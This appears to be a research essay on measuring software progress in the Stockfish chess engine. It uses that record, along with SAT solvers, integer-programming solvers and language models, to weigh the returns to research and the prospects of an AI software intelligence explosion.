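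The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, research input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. In the long run, each doubling of research input therefore produces r doublings of efficiency.

If software did all its own research on a fixed set of computers, making I proportional to A, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, growth would then accelerate if r were above 1, becoming infinite in finite time in the model, and slow down if r were below 1.

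Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a program that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Stockfish doesn't write its own improvements, so its progress doesn't switch from slowing to speeding up at r = 1.

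### The estimate

For research input, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. For efficiency, they took the Elo gains that Stockfish's developers had measured since 2013 and converted them with the formula

A = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

This gave them 255 data points, including a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Such a jump would be almost impossible if the noise were normally distributed, and assuming so could distort the other estimates, so they allowed for occasional large upward jumps. They fitted the model by finding the parameter values that made the record most probable, then repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to estimate the standard errors.

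| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | What the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice as many tests a day make progress 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | After efficiency doubles, the same testing gives 28% slower progress |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Each doubling of efficiency requires 2.3 times as many tests a day to keep up the pace |

The estimate of r is a little over one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out a value of 1 or higher. Even at the estimated value, if research input rose in proportion to efficiency, growth would slow by only about 6% with each doubling.

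The data provide some evidence that testing matters at all. If λ were zero, a result this strong would occur about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times more probable under the model with a free λ than under one with λ fixed at zero. They chose the 80% mark to keep the 2020 jump in the first part, because otherwise the comparison depended mainly on which model fitted the jump better. They considered the evidence weaker than they would like and thought more controls might overturn it.

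The same method worked much less well for the US economy, where research input and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating the exponents λ and β separately. Stockfish's testing and efficiency were less closely correlated, so λ and β are easier to separate.

A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This method assumes the current pace can last. According to the fitted model, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish was still benefiting from easier early gains and its efficiency growth should eventually slow.

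Stockfish's releases only partly fit that account. In the developers' five-second games, the gain per release fell by two-thirds between versions 8 and 11, then recovered after Stockfish added the neural network. More testing may explain some of the recovery, and the releases were unevenly spaced. But the network probably also made new easy improvements possible, which an equation with fixed values of θ and β can't represent.

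### Converting Elo points into efficiency

With the constant 142.987, every 99 Elo points count as a doubling of efficiency, since 142.987 × ln 2 = 99.1. The constant appears to come from the Stockfish developers' formula for 60-second games, which gives 1.43 Elo points for each 1% of extra speed. They meant the formula for speed-ups of up to about 5%, and this use appears to extend it far beyond that range. At 55% a year, efficiency grows about 80-fold in ten years.

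Any error in the constant carries straight over to r. Suppose a doubling is really worth half as many points. The same Elo record then contains twice as many doublings, and the slowdown is spread over all of them. β halves, λ stays the same, and r doubles. In general, if a doubling is worth k points,

r = 0.825 × 99.1 / k ≈ 82 / k

At 50 points per doubling, r would be about 1.64, with a standard error of 0.30. It would fall to 1 at 82 points per doubling. The conversion doesn't affect λ or the p-value, so the evidence that testing matters stays the same.

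Several measurements can take the place of the constant:

| Basis for the conversion | Elo points per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speed-ups, 10-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, fast games | 126 | 0.65 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 99 | 0.83 |
| Eight times the time, from 60 seconds | 73 | 1.13 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 60-second games | 41 | 2.0 |

The measurement from 60-second games directly tests how well the formula extrapolates. An eightfold increase in time gained 218 points, while the formula's constant predicts 297.

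The comparison of Stockfish 14 and 17 suggests a larger error. With 60 seconds each and unbalanced openings, version 17 led by 164 points, which the constant converts into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency, but according to *Useful data*, version 14 would need about 16 times as much time to draw level. This is partly an extrapolation, because the developers tested ratios only up to eight, where version 17 still led by 46 points. With balanced openings, the lead at equal time was 72 points, which the constant converts into a 1.6-fold gain, although version 14 would still need about 16 times as much time to draw level.

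Self-play inflation biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because the Elo record comes from games between versions of Stockfish. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 13's lead over Stockfish 3 was about two-thirds larger in the Stockfish team's tests than on CCRL's list. If the record were inflated by that much and the constant were not, r would fall to about 0.5. But the constant also comes from games between copies of one engine, so some of the inflation should cancel out.

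Hippke's matches suggest that it didn't cancel completely. With the constant, the team's figure of 631 points converts to an 83-fold gain in efficiency, but Stockfish 3 needed only about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. Those games were fast, and the ratio would probably be larger in slow ones. Between Stockfish 14 and 17, it rises from 6 in 10-second games to 16 in 60-second games.

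A single constant is also doubtful because newer versions gain less from extra time. The two pairs of versions fit this pattern, with 126 points per doubling for the older pair and 41 for the newer one, though differences in time control must explain some of the gap. If newer versions gain less per doubling, recent Elo gains represent more doublings of efficiency than equal gains did ten years ago. Treating them alike makes progress seem to slow more than it did, which raises the estimate of β and lowers that of r.

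The published standard error of 0.15 includes none of this uncertainty. Measuring how much extra time each version needs to match the next, always at the same time control, would avoid converting Elo, but the result would apply only to that time control. Erdil and colleagues caution that software progress is hard to express as a single multiplier, because an innovation may save more computing in large applications than in small ones.

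### What the number of tests measures

Erdil and colleagues warn that effort may also respond to progress, because people may put more work into a field when it looks promising. When the neural network arrived, for example, Stockfish's developers had many new ideas to try, so testing and progress could have risen together even if the extra tests caused only part of the gain. If developers instead tested more when improvements were hard to find, the estimate would understate the effect of testing. Researchers could correct for this by finding something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

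The way Fishtest decides when to stop a test could also link the number of tests to the size of the gains. It stops a test once the evidence is clear enough, so large improvements need far fewer games than small ones. The same computers can therefore finish more tests when programmers are finding large gains. This effect is probably small, since most of the changes developers test don't help.

It is also unclear whether the number of tests measures human effort or computing power. Each test needs a programmer with an idea and computers to play the games. When there is a backlog of ideas to test, adding processors increases the number of completed tests without any extra programming. Only more programming can raise the number when processors are idle.

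Testing takes a lot of computing. If every game lasts 40 moves and both sides use all their time, testing a two-point improvement would take one processor core nearly five months. Even if each test took only 20 days, the nearly 13,000 tests for version 15 would have taken one core about 700 years.

If progress depends on both people and computers, r overstates what extra programmers could achieve by themselves. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give a simple correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Suppose that 1% more computing for experiments raises the effective research input by ε%, and that people account for the rest. With computing held fixed, the returns to human effort alone are

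(1 − ε) × r

If computing and people mattered equally, ε would be 0.5, and Stockfish's r of 0.825 would fall to about 0.41. Even an r of 1.64, which follows from 50 points per doubling, would fall to 0.82, also below 1.

The formula assumes that people can partly make up for a lack of computing, which is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this at four AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Fishtest would be a convenient place to try this.

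The number of tests also leaves out the computing used to train Stockfish's networks and the work behind the Leela data that Stockfish 16 used. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could reasonably count either just the people working on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller. A broader measure that grew more slowly than the number of Fishtest tests would tend to give a higher r.

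### Hanson's explanation for matched rates

If the number of tests mainly reflects computing power, then hardware has helped to produce Stockfish's software gains. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar explanation for algorithms in general in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013). He was puzzled that algorithms in several fields had improved at roughly the same rate as hardware, even though large companies develop chips and small, scattered groups develop most algorithms. Some of his evidence came from a draft of Grace's report, which attributed progress in chess about equally to hardware and software.

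Hanson considered several common causes and favoured one in which hardware determines how fast software improves. Programmers may always have more ideas than they have computing power to try, so better computers let them find the good ones sooner. In a later addition to the post, Hanson suggested that programmers may also already know better algorithms that have too much overhead to be useful on small machines, and may adopt them as computers become more powerful. This is close to what Christiano calls adaptation.

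These explanations imply different results when new software runs on old computers. An algorithm that became useful only on bigger machines should do badly on a slow one, while an algorithm that took a lot of computing to discover may run well almost anywhere. Zhukov's match, in which Stockfish beat Fruit with about a thousandth of the time, supports the second explanation for much of Stockfish's progress up to 2020. Kominek argued similarly in the thread with Zhukov and syzygy that today's Stockfish would not exist if its developers had only had phones to work on, even though it now runs on phones.

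Hanson also predicted that algorithms that run one step at a time would improve more slowly, while parallel ones would keep their pace, because individual processors were no longer speeding up as quickly but their number kept growing. Chess doesn't fit this well. By syzygy's estimate, single-core chess software improved far more between 2005 and 2020 than the cores themselves did. But Fishtest can play thousands of games at once, so parallel hardware can speed up the discovery of improvements to an engine that runs on one core. Hanson's explanation can still hold if it applies to the computers used for research rather than the ones that run the finished program.

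One reader replied that much of the progress in algorithms came from specialised programming languages and better compilers. Hanson had already considered better programming tools and doubted that they mattered so much. In chess they seem to have had a modest effect, since Laskos allowed less than one doubling of speed in ten years for compilers, 64-bit code and new processor instructions combined.

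Software progress may also match hardware progress less closely than Hanson's examples suggest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Grace's report and summarised it in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. According to the summary, programs for solving logic problems had improved by only 5% to 15% a year in recent competitions, far more slowly than hardware. The physics simulations in the report had improved about equally from hardware and software, but they had been selected because their software was known to have improved.

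Epoch AI nevertheless sees the historical link as a reason for caution, since software progress might slow if hardware stopped improving. Forethought adds that researchers may have been finding the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, and would run out of them sooner if the scale stayed fixed. But Forethought also notes that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same machines. With a more efficient engine, Stockfish's developers could test in shorter games, but only for changes that work equally well in long ones.

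## What chess suggests about algorithmic progress in AI

Christiano offered a prize for a chess experiment because he wanted to know how easily AI software can improve, a question he had been discussing with the researcher Carl Shulman. If AI systems do most AI research, the effort put into software could multiply within a few years. The consequences would depend on how much progress the extra effort produced. Others have used chess to argue about spare capacity in existing computers, software that improves itself, and whether clever ideas matter much.

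### Inferences from chess

In the comments under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano wrote that if doubling research effort turned out to double performance in several fields, he would expect something similar from neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would be more sceptical. He thought chess was far from the most relevant field, but it has a long history and clear measurements.

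Stockfish beat Fruit using about a thousandth as much time, so programmers must have found large improvements that did not need bigger computers to run. The return on their effort is much less clear, because Erdil and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on how they converted Elo points. Stockfish's testing also grew too gradually to show what a sudden hundredfold increase in testing would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much an AI could gain by working on its own design. Grace, whose report the institute published in 2013, cited him for the idea that software minds might improve as quickly as their algorithms can. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion" might take about that long. Matches between old and new chess engines suggest a doubling every 13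 to 23 months, which is within that range.

Whether returns in chess diminish depends on the unit of measurement. Grace advised measuring outputs in the same unit as inputs when asking whether self-improvement would accelerate. For an AI that spends computing on research, that unit is computing saved, and by this measure chess software has kept improving quickly even where Elo gains have shrunk. This favours Yudkowsky's side of the argument. However, progress did not speed up sharply when engines overtook the best humans. This is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a chess engine can't do research on chess engines.

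In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke predicted that future algorithms would get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware, as Stockfish 8 had done with older machines. He saw a particular risk in AI that takes far more computing to create than to run, because many comparatively slow machines could run copies of it once it existed.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. Pocket Fritz reached grandmaster strength on a phone, and according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open AI models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But nobody could use the spare capacity of a 1990s PC until programmers had written better software, which took about 20 years and millions of test games on later computers. Hippke also recognised that new software may need hardware that old machines lack. If advanced AI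 depends on a new kind of chip, older computers are not part of the overhang.

Hippke contrasted his result with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Hippke summarizes the essay as saying that extra computing brings gains of orders of magnitude, and clever algorithms gains of a factor of two or less. Chess would be a counterexample to that claim, since Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. The essay makes more sense as a claim that general methods that can use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

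Chess fits that version fairly well. General methods have won, but with a lot of specialised engineering. A trained network made Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function redundant, and automatic tuning has replaced much of the programmers' judgement about numerical settings. But people designed the pruning rules that make Stockfish's search so efficient, and they designed NNUE around the fact that a chess move changes very few inputs. Deep Blue's team also chose to add chess knowledge when it could have made the machine faster.

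### Old and new solvers for logic problems

A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that computer scientists had already run a similar experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one.

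The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had Xeon processors and dated from 2019. Each side had three solvers, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The figures below count a problem as solved if any of the three solvers managed it:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

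This comparison covers all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers, which nobody has published for chess. Upgrading only the computer allows 37 more problems to be solved, as does upgrading only the solvers. Upgrading both adds 111, so a third of the gain appears only when the two are combined. Averaging over the two possible orders of upgrading credits hardware and software with half the gain each. The interaction may be larger than measured, because the new solvers on the new computer solved all but two of the problems.

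The averages for individual solvers suggest that software contributed slightly more than hardware. On average, the new solvers solved 94 problems on the old computer, and the old ones solved 80 on the new computer.

The individual results also include a clear case of software adapted to newer hardware. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one. Glucose, from 2016, solved 188 on the new computer and 106 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that the developers of MapleSat19 had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, Grasp solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the 2019 one, while siege solved 37 and 93. Testing only one old program would therefore have given a very misleading estimate of how much 20 years of hardware progress helped.

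Fichte and colleagues were reluctant to repeat the contest as an open competition, because developers might then optimise new solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison. Christiano wanted such solvers, because he was asking how much people could have got out of an old machine. The published contest therefore probably understates what modern programmers could do with a 1999 computer.

### Linear and integer programming

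Airlines, factories and power companies use linear programming to find the best plan when all costs and limits rise in proportion to the quantities involved. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern PC. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver of each period. To measure hardware separately, they ran old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern PC, and found a speed-up of about 20. The last column here converts each gain into doublings, as for Stockfish:

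| Field | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 9 times | 20 times | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 50 times | 20 times | 43% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, 2013–2021 | 32 times | 8 times | 38% |

The software figures cover only problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in the main integer-programming benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even on the modern PC. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds to solve these.

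No single speed-up figure can include those problems fairly. If an unsolved problem counts as taking the full time limit, software's gain is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a one-day limit. Counting each unsolved problem as ten times the one-day limit raises the gain to 1,647-fold. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately.

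They also described how progress on a problem typically unfolds. When an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is nearly always better algorithms. Both algorithms and hardware then speed up the solution until the problem becomes easy, and after that most of the gains come from hardware. Chess shows a similar dependence on difficulty, since the compute-equivalent gain between Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1 was 16 times larger at the higher of Kominek's two levels of play.

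Other estimates for integer programming are far higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes commercial solvers that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a similar 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold gain from hardware. By comparison, Koch and colleagues' 50-fold gain is a doubling about every three and a half years. The higher estimates start a decade earlier, when solvers may have had more easy improvements left, and how a study treats problems that old solvers couldn't finish can change the result enormously. The two hardware figures differ even more, so they can't both measure how much a newer PC speeds up one solver.

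A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, puts the combined gain since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Koch and colleagues' total of 1,000 is at the bottom of that range.

### Grace's other fields

Grace concluded from six fields that software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, but there is much less evidence for some of those fields than for others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the range "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated it since 2013.

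Measured progress in SAT solving depends heavily on the choice of problems. For 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. The average fall was 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and 9% for those that had taken less than a second. But in a collection that one researcher had chosen to illustrate progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001. Grace gave more weight to the competitions because their organisers had chosen the problems before anyone knew the results.

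Selection bias is a worse problem in physics. Grace quotes a claim that between 1970 and 1995, algorithms sped up simulations of magnetic materials by seven orders of magnitude and computers by three. The claim comes from a report that argued for funding such simulations. The record for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing used for each record also grew about 10,000-fold, and Grace could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing.

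Progress in Go looked the most like progress in chess. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and doubling the computing added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace estimated that hardware supplied about half of the progress. Less than three years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, a result that was hard to predict from the earlier steady progress.

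### Language models

For language models, unlike chess engines, researchers usually count the computing used in training. They ask how much less of it a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months, a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They put the doubling time for efficiency in most other fields, including game playing, at one to two years.

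Over roughly the same period, the computing behind language models grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in doublings, this growth accounts for 62% of the total gain, and algorithms account for the other 38%. But most of the growth in computing came from bigger budgets, because Moore's law would have supplied only about a 32-fold gain in ten years. Chess rating lists use ordinary PCs, so they don't reflect a comparable increase in spending. "Hardware" therefore means different things in the two comparisons.

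The 22,000-fold figure may also be too high, because of a problem that also affects the regression of chess ratings on computing power. Newer AI models have both better algorithms and more computing power, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by a factor of about ten.

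Gundlach and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training small models with and without particular innovations, much as Stockfish's developers switch off parts of the search. They found the same kind of overlap between techniques. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, such as better training data, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

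They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. The largest came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called an LSTM. At a low level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much. They extended these curves to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, which was well below the largest:

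| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain in doublings. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years learning to scale them, as they did with transformers. An old chess engine on a modern PC has the same disadvantage.

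With gains of this kind, the rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that all use one further innovation, which doubles efficiency at every size. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant, but relative to an LSTM it grows by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size.

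### Is scale dependence the same as adaptation?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show what is at stake. If C is an AI's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training computing, the usual assumption is

C = A × T

An extreme form of scale dependence would instead give

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. Raising A to 10,000 leaves C unchanged, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. If T also rises to 10,000, C becomes 100 million, whereas with the old algorithms it would be only 1 million. If AI progress worked this way, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms and gain very little until someone built bigger computers.

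The same work offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results, one that parallels adaptation in chess. Researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for and find improvements that work at a fixed scale.

Chess gives this second explanation some support. Stockfish beat Fruit with about ten seconds for a whole game, so programmers must have found plenty of improvements that work with small amounts of computing. But Stockfish's developers had a strong reason to look for them, since they test most changes in very fast games. Small language models have so far shown much smaller gains, and we can't tell from chess whether that is because few such improvements exist or because few people have looked for them.

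If scale dependence is a basic property of AI algorithms, small experiments will also miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Some of Stockfish's search settings behaved this way, failing in short games and succeeding in long ones. A chess developer can run a longer test in days, while a full-sized training run can take months on an AI company's largest computers.

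Training data complicates the comparison further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with combinations of old and new recipes and old and new collections of text. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their computing budget was about a thousandth of the one behind Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 figures. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Gundlach and colleagues had allowed at most a factor of three for data, though the two studies measure performance differently. On Patel and Han's figures, better recipes, the best-known kind of algorithmic progress, contributed less than better data.

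### Falling prices and falling loss

Two recent trends look like faster software progress than anything in chess. One is the falling price of running a language model at a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Epoch AI that prices may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites estimates that the cost of passing two mathematics benchmarks fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year.

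The price of using an AI model reflects the cost of chips and electricity, how busy the provider keeps its machines, and its profit margin, as well as the efficiency of its software. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which lowers the price per question even if total computing doesn't fall. Similarly, a chess match on equal hardware doesn't count the computing used to train Stockfish's network.

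The other trend concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its errors as loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluator METR, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

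More computing, better data and better algorithms all reduce loss, so a plot of loss against release date can't separate their effects. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of research and delayed growth in computing almost at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. The Swedish chess list's jump in 2008 also had mixed causes. Other lists with fixed hardware helped Grace separate them, but there is no similar series with fixed computing to compare with OpenAI's.

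Loss also misses some software progress entirely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127.

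Loss can still be a suitable measure for its intended purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. A regulator assessing a model's capability may not care whether it came from a bigger computer or a better algorithm.

### Objections to chess as a case study

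One commenter under Christiano's post objected that chess is a biased sample, because people study its history for being long and smooth, and a long history means that progress was slow. In other fields, a single paper has cut the computation needed for a problem by 20 orders of magnitude, while some problems have seen almost no software progress since the early days of computing. Grace addressed such worries by preferring problems that people singled out before they knew how progress would go. Chess does well by that standard, because Shannon and others chose it as a test for computers around 1950. The objection is much stronger against using chess to predict smooth progress elsewhere, though Go also had a smooth record.

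Chess also has fixed rules and undisputed results. Stockfish's developers can detect a gain of two rating points by playing enough games, but nobody can measure an AI's judgement or honesty so precisely. Grace warned that qualities which are easy to measure probably improve faster than vaguer ones, so chess may overstate progress on what people care about. Chess is a better guide to AI tasks with clear measures of success than to ones that depend on human opinion. For example, pretraining has a fixed goal, predicting text, and programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding.

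The flattening of Elo near perfect play is easier to deal with, because compute-equivalent gain mostly avoids it. Stockfish 17's Elo lead over Stockfish 14 more than halves when the openings are balanced, but Stockfish 14 still needs about the same amount of extra time to catch up. AI benchmark scores also flatten near their maximum. If a model scores 98%, its successor can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. Chess still differs from tasks such as scientific research, which have no obvious equivalent of perfect play.

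The compute used in training is a more serious difficulty. Another commenter cited the Go program KataGo, which used a single processor core and almost no search to reach 5 dan on an online server. Older programs couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters. Because the underlying algorithms were fairly old, the commenter credited hardware that had made it practical to train large networks. Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that neural network research follows different rules from other software research, so returns in one should still be informative about the other.

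That reply supports using chess as evidence about the returns to research, but not about how to divide credit between hardware and software. For most of their history, chess engines did nearly all their computing during the game, while language models do most of their learning beforehand. The closest match in AI is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining computing would have, at a much higher cost per answer. As in chess, a user can get better results by allowing more time.

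Finally, chess research has always been small, and much of it amateur. AI companies have far more money and people, so they may already have found the easy improvements that a hobbyist would take years to reach. The low level of effort doesn't by itself make the chess evidence useless, because the returns estimate depends on how progress responds when effort grows. The bigger problem is that chess programmers borrowed so many ideas from others. Robert Houdart, who wrote the engine Houdini, said in an interview in Grace's report that programmers once had to invent every part of an engine themselves but could now find techniques and examples online. Stockfish later drew on neural-network research that other people had funded. Doubling the number of chess programmers would not have doubled the supply of these outside ideas, whereas a company that automates AI research would add effort to the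 field that produces them.
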